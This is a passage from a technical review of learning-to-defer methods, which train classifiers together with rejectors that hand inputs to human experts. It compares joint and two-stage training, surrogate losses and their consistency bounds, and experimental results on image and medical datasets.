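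Mao and colleagues tested only one of the three, the mean absolute error. They used SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, and CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain small images in 10 and 100 classes. The table gives their 2023 abstention loss, averaged over three runs, next to that of the better of two score-based methods on each data set.

| Data set | Joint training, mean absolute error | Better score-based method | Two-stage training |
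|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 2.22% | 1.61% | 0.94% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.64% | 3.62% | 3.31% |
| CIFAR-100 | 14.99% | 10.40% | 9.23% |

Joint training matched the score-based method only on CIFAR-10. Two-stage training, which can use ordinary cross-entropy for the predictor, had the lowest loss on all three datasets. The theorem settled whether a consistent joint surrogate exists, but joint training was still not the better choice in practice.

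### Several experts

Mao and colleagues point out that these bounds extend to a cost $c(x)$ that varies with the input. Allowing several experts is a bigger change, because the sign of a single score no longer determines who answers. The rejector instead has to find the smallest of $J+1$ expected losses while the predictor is still being trained.

As of late 2026, there appears to be no published consistency theorem for a joint surrogate with more than two classes, several fixed experts and a rejector that need not follow the predictor's confidence. Most work has avoided the problem, either by scoring classes and experts together or by fixing the predictor before training the rejector. Mao's January 2025 dissertation uses a single set of scores to train the predictor and rejector jointly for several experts, and considers a separate rejector for several experts only in its two-stage chapter.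 The joint loss in *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) also uses one function for labels and experts.

Two papers from 2026 come close. Montreuil and colleagues train a softmax output for the classes and, for each expert, a separate output that estimates the probability that the expert is right. They prove that a small excess surrogate loss implies a small excess deferral loss, with a constant of $\max\{2\sqrt2,\sqrt{2J/\lambda}\}$, where $\lambda/J$ is the weight of each expert in the loss. The system has no separate rejector and defers when the highest expert probability exceeds the highest class probability, so the objection from 2016 still applies. If a single expert is right 70% of the time on every input, the system defers whenever the highest class probability is below 0.7, and in the one-dimensional example a confidence threshold like this performed worse than a separate rejector.

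Liu, Regol and colleagues (2026), in *Bayes-Consistent Losses for Adaptive Inference in Classification*, do train a separate rejector, which they call a router. It assigns probabilities $q_1(x),\dots,q_T(x)$ to $T$ classifiers, and all of them learn at the same time from the loss

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}q_t(x)\left[\sum_{k\ne y}\max\Big\{0,\;g_{t,k}+\tfrac1{K-1}\Big\}+\tfrac{K}{K-1}\,c_t\right].$$

Here $g_{t,k}$ is the score that classifier $t$ gives to class $k$, with each classifier's scores summing to zero, and $c_t$ is the cost of using that classifier. The inner sum is again a constrained hinge loss. Its lowest expected value is $\frac{K}{K-1}$ times the lowest achievable error rate, so it also does not depend on how the remaining probability is divided. The excess loss of the whole system is at most $T(K-1)$ times the excess surrogate loss, which is a factor of six for three classifiers and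 three classes. This linear bound is better than the square-root bounds of 2023. In a synthetic test with three classifiers and three classes, the trained router's decisions closely matched those of the Bayes rule.

However, the classifiers in this theorem are trained, unlike fixed experts. Each one learns to predict a label from $x$ and additional information, such as a numerical encoding of a language model's answer. A radiologist's reading could be part of that information, but a trained classifier would give the final answer. The theorem compares the system with the best classifiers of this kind, which is a different target from the deferral loss.

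The remaining step looks short. Keep one trained classifier, with router probability $q_0(x)$, and give each fixed expert the term $\frac{K}{K-1}c_j(x,y)$ in place of a hinge loss. With the best scores for the classifier, the expected loss at $x$ is

$$\frac{K}{K-1}\Big[q_0(x)\big(1-\max_k\eta_k(x)\big)+\sum_{j=1}^{J}q_j(x)\,\mathbb E\big[c_j(x,Y)\mid X=x\big]\Big].$$

This is smallest when the router puts all its probability on the option that the Bayes rule selects. The calculation identifies the minimizer but does not cover functions that only come near it, which a consistency theorem must do. Such a loss would also have the practical drawbacks that Liu and colleagues acknowledge in theirs. Full joint training can require a lot of computation, and the hinge loss can be harder to optimize than a logarithmic one.

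## Training the predictor first, 2018–2022: what is lost when it ignores the experts

Two-stage training avoids most of the difficulties of joint training because each stage is an ordinary learning problem, and the first needs no data about experts. The drawback is that the predictor learns to be accurate on average over all inputs, including those the system will later defer. Between 2019 and 2022, several groups worked out how much accuracy the system can lose as a result and when it loses none.

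### A frozen predictor and two estimates of error

In *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019) built an early two-stage system for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that doctors diagnose from photographs of the retina. They first trained a neural network on doctors' grades to decide whether a patient needs a specialist. They then kept that network fixed and trained two smaller ones. One estimated the chance that the first network was wrong on an image, and the other estimated the chance that a doctor was wrong, using disagreement between doctors as a stand-in for error. The system kept the images where its estimated advantage over the doctors was largest and left the rest to them.

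Doctors alone had an error rate of about 5.5%, the network alone about 4%, and the combination about 3.5%. Some of the improvement came from second opinions, because each image the network took over freed a doctor to grade another a second time. When Raghu and colleagues ranked the images by true error probabilities instead of estimated ones, the error fell much further, so much of the room for improvement was in the second stage.

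The survey *AI, Meet Human* describes the same recipe as typical of staged systems: fit a classifier, fit a model of the expert's mistakes, and let whichever has the lower estimated error answer. For a frozen predictor, this is the right rule. Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez (2021), in *Differentiable Learning Under Triage*, proved it for one expert and a system that may defer at most a fixed share of its inputs. If $M$ is the expert's answer, the best rejector for a given $h$ has $r(x)=1$ when

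$$\Pr(h(X)\neq Y\mid X=x)-\Pr(M\neq Y\mid X=x)>t,$$

and $r(x)=0$ otherwise. The threshold $t$ is zero if there is no limit on deferral, and a tight limit raises it. The theorem holds for any frozen predictor, good or bad. Accurate error estimates therefore solve the second stage, but they cannot make up for a poor choice of predictor in the first.

### Training a predictor to complement the expert

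Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar (2020), in *Learning to Complement Humans*, argued that a model with limited capacity should spend it on the cases that people find hard. One of their joint methods learns a probability $q(x)$ of consulting the expert together with the predictor's class probabilities $p(x)$. It minimizes

$$\ell\big(y,\;q(x)\,m+(1-q(x))\,p(x)\big)+\beta\,q(x),$$

where $\ell$ is an ordinary classification loss, $m$ puts probability one on the expert's answer, and $\beta$ is the expert's fee. When $q(x)$ is close to one, $p(x)$ hardly affects the loss, so training concentrates on improving the predictor elsewhere. The method came without a consistency theorem.

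Wilder and colleagues compared joint training with a fixed predictor on two tasks. In Galaxy Zoo, volunteers sort images of galaxies into five types. In CAMELYON16, pathologists look for breast cancer that has spread to the lymph nodes. The table shows how much joint training reduced the total loss (errors plus fees), averaged over fees from 0 to 0.2, for a second method that estimates the value of asking the expert and can combine the expert's answer with the model's own evidence.

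| Task | Network | Reduction, equal error costs | Reduction, missed cancers count double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galaxy Zoo | One layer | 38.9% | – |
| Galaxy Zoo | Two layers, 50 hidden units | 9.0% | – |
| Galaxy Zoo | Two layers, 100 hidden units | 8.9% | – |
| CAMELYON16 | One layer | 4.5% | 5.1% |
| CAMELYON16 | Two layers, 20 hidden units | 1.8% | 1.9% |
| CAMELYON16 | Two layers, 50 hidden units | 0.03% | 1.7% |

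The smallest networks gained most from joint training, as one would expect if limited capacity is the problem. But the first method did not follow this pattern on Galaxy Zoo, where joint training reduced the loss by 10–15% with one layer and by 29% with two. The CAMELYON16 results are also uncertain, because only 127 images had pathologists' answers and some of the differences were not statistically significant.

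The errors on CAMELYON16 show how a jointly trained model can complement the pathologists. More than 68% of the pathologists' mistakes fell in a region that contained only 10% of the images. In that region, the fixed model had an error rate of 29% and the jointly trained model made no errors. The jointly trained model made more mistakes than the fixed model in a region where the pathologists were almost always right, but overall it reduced loss by 2%.

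### Two groups and a predictor with one label

A small example with the same structure as the earlier one about routine and unusual scans isolates the problem. Group A makes up 60% of inputs and has label 0, and group B makes up 40% and has label 1. The predictor must give every input the same label. A single expert is right on A and wrong on B, and the rejector can tell the groups apart. There are only two possible predictors and four possible rejectors, so we can list the deferral loss of every pair.

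| Rejector | Predictor always answers 0 | Predictor always answers 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Never defers | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Defers A | 0.4 | **0** |
| Defers B | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Defers everything | 0.4 | 0.4 |

As with the scans, the first stage picks the predictor that is more accurate on its own, which answers 0, and no rejector can then bring the loss below 0.4. The best pair answers 1, defers A and makes no mistakes. More data would not help two-stage training, because the first stage has already found the most accurate predictor. The 2023 bound for the two-stage surrogate does not rule out this outcome.

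If a second expert is added who is right on B, the system with label 0 can keep A and defer B to that expert. Its loss falls to zero and the gap closes, even though the first stage still ignores both experts. If the second expert is a copy of the first, neither the predictor nor the experts are right on B, and the loss stays at 0.4. Adding experts therefore helps only if at least one of them is right on inputs the predictor gets wrong.

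A second expert that is sometimes wrong on B, or that charges a fee, closes only part of the gap. If it is right on B with probability 0.75, two-stage training has a loss of $0.4\cdot0.25=0.1$. If it is always right on B but charges a fee of 0.3, the loss is $0.4\cdot0.3=0.12$. The best pair still has zero loss in both cases because it needs only the first expert.

Training the predictor first can do worse than joint training even when the expert is always right, if the rejector is limited. Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams*, studied decisions such as whether to offer a customer a promotion, where past data show only the result of the action taken. In their example, the human makes perfect decisions but charges for them, and the model and the router (their rejector) can each draw only one straight line through the data. The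 first stage draws a compromise line with mistakes on both sides, and the router may then send every case to the human. Joint training fits the model to one part of the data where a straight line works well, and sends only the rest to the human. Gao and colleagues note that the two procedures can perform equally well if the first stage happens to find the model that joint training would have chosen.

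### How deferred inputs pull the predictor away

Okati and colleagues found a general condition under which a predictor trained to answer everything is suboptimal once the system can defer. It applies to predictors with adjustable parameters $\theta$ and a smooth loss. At the parameters that minimize the average loss over all inputs, the average gradient is zero. This gradient is the sum of one part from the inputs the system keeps and another from those it defers. If the deferred part is not zero, neither is the kept part, so a small change in $\theta$ would reduce the loss on the kept inputs. The change would not affect the system's loss on the deferred inputs, because the expert answers those.

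We can see this in the two-group example by letting the predictor output a single number $\theta$ for all inputs and measuring squared error. The training loss is $0.6\,\theta^2+0.4\,(1-\theta)^2$, which is smallest at $\theta=0.4$. The predictor's squared error is then 0.16 on A and 0.36 on B, compared with 0 and 1 for the expert. The best rejector defers A and keeps B, for a system loss of $0.4\cdot0.36=0.144$. At $\theta=0.4$, the gradient of the training loss is $1.2\,\theta=0.48$ from group A and $-0.8\,(1-\theta)=-0.48$ from group B. The predictor's error on A doesn't affect the system's loss, because the expert handles A, but the gradient from A still keeps $\theta$ from reaching 1, where the system's loss would be zero.

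This suggests an algorithm that alternates between finding the best deferral decisions for the current predictor and retraining the predictor on the inputs it keeps. In the example, one round of retraining moves $\theta$ to 1. Okati and colleagues proved that the loss falls at each step under mild conditions on the step size and the smoothness of the loss, but the algorithm may stop at a local minimum. Even for strongly convex losses, their theorem only bounds the final distance from the best system by a constant, which grows without limit as the permitted share of deferrals approaches one. The deferral decisions during training also use the true labels, so the system needs a separate rejector at the end to imitate them on new inputs.

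A test of the idea used 72 synthetic points that followed two different curves, a predictor that could fit only one curve, and an expert whose precision varied.

| Predictor | Rejector | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to answer everything | None | 0.0053 |
| Trained to answer everything | Best for this predictor | 0.0020 |
| Trained with deferral | Best for the other predictor | 0.0031 |
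| Trained with deferral | Best for this predictor | 0.0009 |

Adding a rejector to the ordinary predictor achieved three quarters of the total improvement. Retraining the predictor then cut the remaining error by more than half. But with the wrong rejector, the retrained predictor did worse than the ordinary one, because retraining had sacrificed accuracy on inputs that this rejector left to it. A change in which experts are available could have the same effect, which is an argument for a predictor that does not depend on particular experts.

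### The worst-case gap

Charusaie and colleagues asked how large the loss from two-stage training can be, given the complexity of the predictor and rejector classes. They measured complexity by the VC dimension $d$, the largest number of points that functions in a class can label in every possible way. Predictors that give every point the same label have $d=1$, since they can give a single point either label but cannot give two points different labels. Straight lines in the plane have $d=3$, since they can split three points in every way if the points are not in a row, but any four points have some labeling that no line can produce.

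The theorem is for two classes, one expert and error-based costs. Let $(\hat h,\hat r)$ be the result of two-stage training with unlimited data and exact minimization of the error in both stages. The theorem considers the worst distribution and expert for each pair of classes, and then the pair of classes with the smallest worst-case gap among those with the given VC dimensions:

$$\frac{1}{d(\mathcal H)+1}\;\le\;\inf_{\mathcal H,\mathcal R}\;\sup_{\text{distribution, expert}}\Big[\mathcal E_{L_{\mathrm{def}}}(\hat h,\hat r)-\mathcal E^*_{L_{\mathrm{def}}}(\mathcal H,\mathcal R)\Big]\;\le\;\frac{d(\mathcal R)}{d(\mathcal H)}.$$

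In the two-group example, $d(\mathcal H)=1$, so the lower bound is one half. This bound applies to the worst distribution, so the 60/40 split can have a smaller gap of 0.4. With a 51/49 split, the first stage still picks label 0 and the gap is 0.49. The gap approaches one half as the groups become equal. A rejector class that can make all four choices in the example has $d(\mathcal R)=2$, so the upper bound is 2, which is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

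The proof of the lower bound generalizes the example. It uses $d+1$ points, where $d = d(\mathcal H)$, with labels that no predictor in the class can fit completely, although for any $d$ of the points some predictor fits all $d$. The first point has probability slightly above $1/(d+1)$, the last slightly below, and every other point exactly $1/(d+1)$. The expert is right everywhere except on the last point. The first stage must misclassify at least one point, and it minimizes its error by misclassifying only the last, which has the lowest probability. The expert is wrong there too, so the system's error is just under $1/(d+1)$. The best predictor and rejector together make no errors, because the predictor misclassifies only the first point and the rejector defers it to the expert.

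This argument requires a rejector that can separate the first point from the last, which the proof ensures by assuming $d(\mathcal R)\ge2$. It also requires a set of $d+1$ points such that the predictor can fit any $d$ of them. Linear classifiers have such sets, and with 30 features they have $d=31$, so the gap can come arbitrarily close to $1/32$, or about 3%. But the VC dimension alone does not guarantee that such a set exists. Suppose the predictors can assign any labels to $d$ particular points and must output 0 everywhere else. This class has VC dimension $d$, but the label at one point never restricts the label at another. The most accurate predictor is then best for every rejector, and the gap is zero. The theorem's lower bound, as stated, therefore does not hold for every class.

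For the upper bound, Charusaie and colleagues used classes in which a predictor can answer 1 on at most $d(\mathcal H)$ points and a rejector can defer at most $d(\mathcal R)$ points. The first stage chooses a predictor that answers 1 where this prevents the most errors. The best pair would defer at most $d(\mathcal R)$ of these points, so its predictor can answer 1 on other points instead. Answering 1 helps least on those other points, which account for at most a fraction $d(\mathcal R)/d(\mathcal H)$ of the errors that $d(\mathcal H)$ well-placed 1s can prevent.

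One suitable pair of classes is enough to bound the smallest worst-case gap, but we can infer little from this about other classes. Suppose we add 99 points to the two-group example, and on these points the predictor can give any answer and the system never defers. Then $d(\mathcal H)=100$ and $d(\mathcal R)/d(\mathcal H)=0.02$. If the new points never occur in practice, the gap is still 0.4. The paper's conclusion that richer predictor classes reduce the gap is true only if the extra flexibility helps on inputs that matter.

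### A limit from the predictor's own error

A more useful limit comes from a step in the same paper's proof of a result on sample size. Let $h^*$ be the Bayes classifier and let $\varepsilon$ be the excess error of the frozen predictor:

$$\varepsilon=\Pr(\hat h(X)\neq Y)-\Pr(h^*(X)\neq Y).$$

At every input, $\hat h$ is at least as likely to be wrong as $h^*$. If we count only the inputs that some rejector keeps, the difference between the two can therefore only shrink, so it is at most $\varepsilon$. This holds for whichever rejector belongs to the best pair $(h',r')$ in $\mathcal H\times\mathcal R$, and so

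$$\mathcal E_{L_{\mathrm{def}}}(\hat h,\hat r)\le\mathcal E_{L_{\mathrm{def}}}(\hat h,r')\le\mathcal E_{L_{\mathrm{def}}}(h^*,r')+\varepsilon\le\mathcal E_{L_{\mathrm{def}}}(h',r')+\varepsilon.$$

The first step holds because $\hat r$ is the best rejector for $\hat h$, and the last because no predictor beats $h^*$ on the inputs that $r'$ keeps. The argument holds for any number of classes or experts and for any expert costs. If the frozen predictor has an error rate of 5% and the best possible classifier has an error rate of 4%, ignoring the experts in the first stage adds at most one percentage point to the system's loss. In the two-group example the Bayes classifier makes no errors, so $\varepsilon=0.4$ and the gap equals this bound.

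The limit fits what Charusaie and colleagues observed on CIFAR-10. Their simulated expert was perfect on five of the ten classes and guessed at random on the others. They trained predictors of eight sizes, from one channel per convolutional layer to 100, and kept the rejector at the largest size. Across ten repetitions, the accuracy advantage of joint training shrank as the predictor grew. They chose simple networks because stronger ones come close to 100% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and leave little gap to measure.

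This result reflects both the gap in the theorem and differences in how well each loss trains. The joint system used a version of Mozannar and Sontag's 2020 surrogate with a tuned weight, while the two-stage system compared the confidence of two separately trained networks. Such differences in training can favor the two-stage approach, as they did in the 2023 abstention experiments.

### When few examples have expert answers

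Joint training requires the expert's answer for each training example. A hospital may have many images with a confirmed diagnosis but few that a particular radiologist has read. Two-stage training can use all the images to train the predictor and needs the radiologist's answers only for the rejector.

Charusaie and colleagues made this precise for the case where $\mathcal H$ contains the Bayes classifier, so that two-stage training has no gap to begin with. Suppose $n_l$ examples have expert answers and $n_u$ do not. Both procedures have an error bound of the form

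$$\text{lowest deferral loss}+\mathfrak R_n(\mathcal H)+\text{terms for the rejector and for chance}.$$

Here $\mathfrak R_n(\mathcal H)$ is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well functions in $\mathcal H$ can fit random labels on $n$ examples. It falls as $n$ grows. In this term, $n=n_u$ for two-stage training and $n=n_l$ for joint training.

Examples without expert answers can greatly reduce the predictor's term in the bound. For a class with VC dimension $d$, the Rademacher complexity is at most $\sqrt{2d\log(en/d)/n}$. With $d=100$, this is 0.33 for 10,000 examples that have expert answers and 0.045 for a million that lack them. The rejector's terms still depend on $n_l$, the number of examples with expert answers, so two-stage training needs expert data for the rejector. Both procedures' bounds also require on the order of $\log(1/\epsilon)/\epsilon^2$ such examples to get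 within $\epsilon$ of the best system, so two-stage training does not improve the rate. These are upper bounds, so a smaller one suggests a smaller error but does not prove it.

A second experiment on CIFAR-10 supported the argument. Charusaie and colleagues used the largest networks and varied the share of training images with expert answers. The two-stage predictor learned from all the images, while the joint system learned only from those with expert answers. Two-stage training was more accurate when few images had expert answers. They also tried a compromise, which first trained the joint system to classify the images without expert answers and then trained it to defer using the images that had them. This did better than joint training alone, but still worse than two-stage training when expert answers were scarce.

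## One set of scores for classes and experts, 2020–2025

Most researchers avoided the difficulties of a separate rejector by treating deferral to each expert as an extra class. The network outputs scores $g_1,\dots,g_{K+J}$, one for each class and each expert, and the system predicts the class or defers to the expert with the highest score. An existing classifier needs only one extra output per expert and a new loss.

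### Deferral as an extra class

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, started from cost-sensitive classification, where each option $i$ has its own cost $c(i)$ on each example. With one expert there are $K+1$ options. Answering class $k$ costs $\mathbf 1[k\ne y]$, and deferring costs $\mathbf 1[m\neq y]$, where $m$ is the expert's answer. Their surrogate is

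$$-\sum_{i=1}^{K+1}\Big(\max_j c(j)-c(i)\Big)\log p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the softmax probability of option $i$. Each option's weight is the amount by which it is cheaper than the most expensive one. A wrong class always costs 1, so the true class has weight 1, deferring has weight 1 if the expert is right, and every other option has weight 0. This gives the loss from the first section, $-\log p_y-\mathbf 1[m=y]\log p_{K+1}$.

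To see why it is consistent, fix $x$ and average over the label and the expert's answer. With $\alpha$ as the probability that the expert is right, the expected loss is

$$-\sum_{k=1}^{K}\eta_k\log p_k-\alpha\log p_{K+1}.$$

The best probabilities are proportional to the weights, which sum to $1+\alpha$:

$$p_k=\frac{\eta_k}{1+\alpha},\qquad p_{K+1}=\frac{\alpha}{1+\alpha}.$$

The probabilities all have the same denominator, so deferral has the highest probability exactly when $\alpha>\max_k\eta_k$, as in the Bayes rule. For the first X-ray and the general doctor, the class probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 become 0.3125, 0.1875 and 0.125, and the probability of deferral is 0.375. The loss is also convex in the scores.

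Mozannar and Sontag said this settled the question Ni and colleagues had left open about abstention, but it did so only for a deferral score that competes with the class scores. The question for a separate rejector stayed open until 2023.

In practice, Mozannar and Sontag suggested multiplying $-\log p_y$ by a tuned weight when the expert is right, so that training emphasizes the examples the expert gets wrong. With any weight other than 1, the minimizer no longer compares $\eta_k$ with $\alpha$, and the proof doesn't apply. Charusaie and colleagues later showed how to extend any consistent classification loss to cost-sensitive problems, and therefore to deferral.

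### One yes-or-no question per option

At the minimum of the loss, the expert's accuracy is $\alpha=p_{K+1}/(1-p_{K+1})$, where $p_{K+1}$ is the softmax probability of deferring. A probability of 0.375 therefore corresponds to an accuracy of 0.6. But a trained network can output $p_{K+1}=0.6$, for which the formula gives an impossible accuracy of 1.5.

Verma and Nalisnick's one-versus-all loss of 2022 avoids this by training a separate binary classifier for each option. With $\phi(t)=\log(1+e^{-t})$, Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024) write it as

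$$\phi(g_y)+\sum_{i\neq y}\phi(-g_i)+\mathbf 1[m=y]\big(\phi(g_{K+1})-\phi(-g_{K+1})\big),$$

where the sum covers the other classes and deferral. The last term reverses the target for deferral when the expert is right. At the minimum, the logistic function $1/(1+e^{-g})$ turns each class score into $\eta_k$ and the deferral score into $\alpha$. The highest score again gives the Bayes rule, and the estimate of the expert's accuracy always lies between 0 and 1.

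### Several experts

Verma, Barrejón and Nalisnick extended both losses to several experts in 2023. Later that year, Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts*, derived a more general family that includes the softmax version. Let $a$ be the option with the highest score. The deferral loss equals

$$\mathbf 1[a\neq y]+\sum_{j=1}^{J}(1-c_j)\,\mathbf 1[a\neq K+j]-\sum_{j=1}^{J}(1-c_j).$$

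If the system defers to expert $j$, for example, everything cancels except $c_j$. The last sum does not depend on the scores, so training can ignore it. Replacing each remaining indicator with an ordinary classification loss gives the surrogate. With the logistic loss, this is

$$-\log p_y-\sum_{j=1}^{J}(1-c_j)\log p_{K+j}.$$

For the first X-ray, with both doctors available, the minimizer assigns a probability of 0.24 to the general doctor, 0.35 to the specialist, and 0.20 to the most likely class.

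Mao and colleagues also proved an H-consistency bound. With error-based costs, the logistic loss and $J$ experts, the excess deferral loss is at most $(J+1)\sqrt{2t}$ when the excess surrogate loss is $t$, ignoring minimizability gaps. For this bound to guarantee an excess deferral loss of at most 0.02, $t$ must be below 0.00005 with one expert and about 0.0000017 with ten. Having many experts also causes training problems, which a later section covers.

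Verma, Barrejón and Nalisnick also proved that an earlier method for several experts, a mixture of experts by Hemmer and colleagues (2022), is not consistent. A simple mixture with one expert shows how a loss of this kind can fail. Suppose a system consults the expert with probability $q$ and otherwise draws a label from its own class probabilities. Training minimizes minus the logarithm of the probability that the final answer is right. If two classes are equally likely and the expert is right with probability $\alpha$ on both, the best class probabilities are one half each, which leaves

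$$-\alpha\log\frac{1+q}{2}-(1-\alpha)\log\frac{1-q}{2}.$$

The minimum for $\alpha\ge\tfrac12$ is at $q=2\alpha-1$. A system that defers when $q$ exceeds one half therefore uses the expert only when $\alpha$ exceeds 0.75, although any expert who is right more than half the time is more accurate than a coin flip. The logarithm penalizes confident mistakes heavily, so the best mixture divides its probability between the expert and the classifier.

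### The unit disc

A single set of scores can also restrict which systems are possible. Mao and colleagues showed this with an example in their 2023 paper on abstention. In a concrete version, $x=(x_1,x_2)$ is uniform on the unit disc and abstaining incurs a loss of 0.3. In the left half of the disc, classes 1 and 2 are equally likely. In the right half, the label is class 1 above the horizontal axis and class 2 below it.

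A linear predictor that uses the sign of $x_2$ and a linear rejector that abstains when $x_1\le0$ achieve the lowest possible expected loss, $0.5\cdot0.3=0.15$. One set of linear scores can't make the same decisions. The abstention score would have to equal the higher class score all along the line $x_1=0$, but the higher class score has a kink at the centre of the disc, where the best class changes, and a linear function has no kinks.

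The size of the loss depends on the example's restriction that every linear function has a weight vector of length one. With class scores $x_2$ and $-x_2$ and an abstention score of $-x_1$, the system abstains on a quarter of the disc, and its loss is 0.20. Without the restriction, we can shrink the class scores to $0.01x_2$ and $-0.01x_2$. The system then abstains where $x_1\le-0.01|x_2|$, which is almost the entire left half of the disc, and its loss is less than 0.001 above the optimum.

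The same trick approximates any linear predictor and linear rejector as closely as we like if inputs almost never fall exactly on the rejector's boundary. The example rules out an exact match, but this may matter little in practice unless training limits the size of the scores, as weight decay does.

### A perfect system that the losses miss

The second limit is that training with these losses can miss a linear predictor and rejector that together make no errors. This happened with both the softmax and one-versus-all losses in the experiment described in the first section. Mozannar and colleagues used an example with three classes, one expert and four regions to prove that the softmax loss can fail in this way even with unlimited data.

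| Region | Share of inputs | True class | Expert | Perfect system | Competing system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 37.5% | 1 | Right | Defers | Class 1 or defers (tie) |
| B | 25% | 2 | Wrong | Class 2 | Class 2 |
| C | 12.5% | 1 | Wrong | Class 1 | Guesses a class |
| D | 25% | 3 | Wrong | Class 3 | Class 3 |

Each option's score is a common value $b$ in one region and 0 in the other three. The perfect system gives class 1 the score $b$ in region C, where no other option is right. The competing system gives class 1 that score in region A instead, where the expert is already right. This leaves all the scores in region C at zero, so the system guesses among the three classes there and is wrong on 8.3% of all inputs.

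The competing system nevertheless has the lower softmax loss for every $b>0$. At $b=2$, its loss is 0.96, compared with 1.22 for the perfect system. This happens because the term $-\log p_y$ penalizes the perfect system for giving class 1 a low probability in region A, even though it defers there.

The published proof covers only the softmax loss, but the same example works for the one-versus-all loss. Moving the high score for class 1 from region C to region A lowers the loss by $\log2-\log(1+e^{-b})$ on 37.5% of inputs and raises it by the same amount on 12.5%. These scores are assigned to whole regions and are not linear, so the evidence for linear scores comes from the experiment.

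### A replacement loss

Mozannar and colleagues proposed a loss that accepts either way of being right:

$$-2\log_2\big(p_y+\mathbf 1[m=y]\,p_{K+1}\big).$$

If the expert is wrong, only probability on the true class reduces the loss. If the expert is right, the network can put its probability on the true class, on deferral, or on both. In the four-region example, the perfect system's loss now goes to zero as $b$ grows, but the competing system's does not, because the true class still has a probability of only one quarter in region C.

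The proof of realizable consistency has two steps. First, the surrogate is never below the deferral loss. When the system makes a mistake, some other option scores at least as high as every correct one, so the correct options together have a probability of at most two thirds, and the surrogate is at least $-2\log_2(2/3)\approx1.17$. Second, multiplying a perfect system's scores by ever larger numbers sends its surrogate loss to zero. The lowest surrogate loss in the class is therefore zero, and a system that reaches it makes no errors. The argument requires a class whose scores can be rescaled freely, such as linear functions.

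The new loss is not jointly convex, but gradient descent on it reached zero training error in the realizable linear experiments. On noisier synthetic data, where the best possible error was about 7.5%, the new loss gave 17.8% error, compared with 21.4% for the best earlier method and 11.2% for the exact integer program.

With this loss, the predictor may learn little about inputs that the system defers. For their other experiments, Mozannar and colleagues therefore mixed ordinary cross-entropy on the classes into the loss and tuned the deferral threshold on validation data. The mixed loss is no longer realizable consistent. They also could not establish whether the original loss was Bayes-consistent, and they left finding a loss with both properties as an open problem.

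### Which losses have both properties

In 2024, Mao, Mohri and Zhong put the replacement loss into a larger family. With one expert and cost $c$, the deferral loss equals

$$c\,\mathbf 1[a\neq y]+(1-c)\,\mathbf 1[a\neq y\text{ and }a\neq K+1].$$

They replaced the two indicators with smooth functions of the corresponding probabilities:

$$c\,\Psi(p_y)+(1-c)\,\Psi(p_y+p_{K+1}),$$

where $\Psi$ is a decreasing function with $\Psi(1)=0$. With $\Psi(t)=-\log t$ and error-based costs, this is the 2023 replacement loss up to a constant factor. They proved realizable consistency for the whole family under mild conditions. They also stated H-consistency bounds for the logarithm and for power functions such as $1-t^{0.7}$, and concluded that the 2023 loss is Bayes-consistent.

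A short calculation contradicts that conclusion. Their theorem treats the expert's answer as a fixed function of $x$. Suppose class 1 has probability 0.6, class 2 has probability 0.4, and the expert always answers class 1. The expected loss is then proportional to

$$-0.6\log(p_1+p_3)-0.4\log p_2,$$

where $p_3$ is the probability of deferring. Any probabilities with $p_1+p_3=0.6$ and $p_2=0.4$ minimize it, including $(0.3,0.4,0.3)$. A system with these probabilities answers class 2 and has an error of 0.6, when 0.4 is possible. Its excess surrogate loss is zero and its excess deferral loss is 0.2, which no H-consistency bound allows. The bound with $\Gamma(t)=\sqrt{2t}$ quoted in the first section is this result, so it does not hold as stated.

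The problem is worse when the expert has information that is not in $x$. If two classes are equally likely and the expert is right 60% of the time on each, deferring is best. The table shows the values that minimize each loss in this case. For the one-versus-all loss, these are separate probabilities and need not sum to one.

| Loss | Each class | Deferral | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, 2020 | 0.3125 | 0.375 | Defer |
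| One-versus-all, 2022 | 0.5 | 0.6 | Defer |
| Replacement, 2023 | 0.4 | 0.2 | Predict |
| Family of 2024 with $\Psi(t)=1-t$ | 0 | 1 | Defer |

The replacement loss has the same weakness as the mixture of experts. On inputs like this one, it leads the system to defer only when the expert is right more than two thirds of the time. With $\Psi(t)=1-t^{0.7}$, the threshold is about 55%, closer to the correct 50%.

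The choice $\Psi(t)=1-t$, which corresponds to the mean absolute error, does have both properties, and for any cost between 0 and 1. The loss simplifies to

$$1-p_y-(1-c)\,p_{K+1},$$

which is the expected deferral loss of a system that picks each option at random with its softmax probability. The option with the highest probability has at least $1/(K+1)$. If that option is worse than the best one by some amount, the random system's excess loss is therefore at least $1/(K+1)$ of that amount. This gives the linear bound $\Gamma(t)=(K+1)\,t$ and, with it, Bayes-consistency. Realizable consistency follows because scaling up a perfect system's scores sends the loss to zero. The open problem of 2023 therefore has a positive answer, but with a different loss from the one that prompted it.

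The choice among these losses made little difference in tests on real data. In 2024, Mao, Mohri and Zhong compared six versions on hate speech, predictions of reoffending, and small images with human labels. The highest and lowest average accuracies differed by less than one percentage point on each data set, and many of the differences were smaller than the variation between runs.

### Both properties with several experts

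In 2025, Mao and colleagues extended the family to several experts in single-stage training. Their loss is

$$\Big(1-J+\sum_{j=1}^{J}c_j\Big)\Psi(p_y)+\sum_{j=1}^{J}(1-c_j)\,\Psi(p_y+p_{K+j}).$$

With error-based costs, the first coefficient is one minus the number of experts who are right. When two or more are right, it is negative, so the loss falls as $\Psi(p_y)$ rises. With the logarithm, the loss then has no lower bound. For example, if two experts are right and each has a probability close to one half, the loss goes to minus infinity as $p_y$ goes to zero.

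The 2025 theorem on realizable consistency for two or more experts therefore requires $\Psi(t)$ to approach 1 as $t$ goes to zero, which rules out the logarithm. According to the paper, every power function $1-t^\nu$ with $\nu>0$ qualifies after rescaling.

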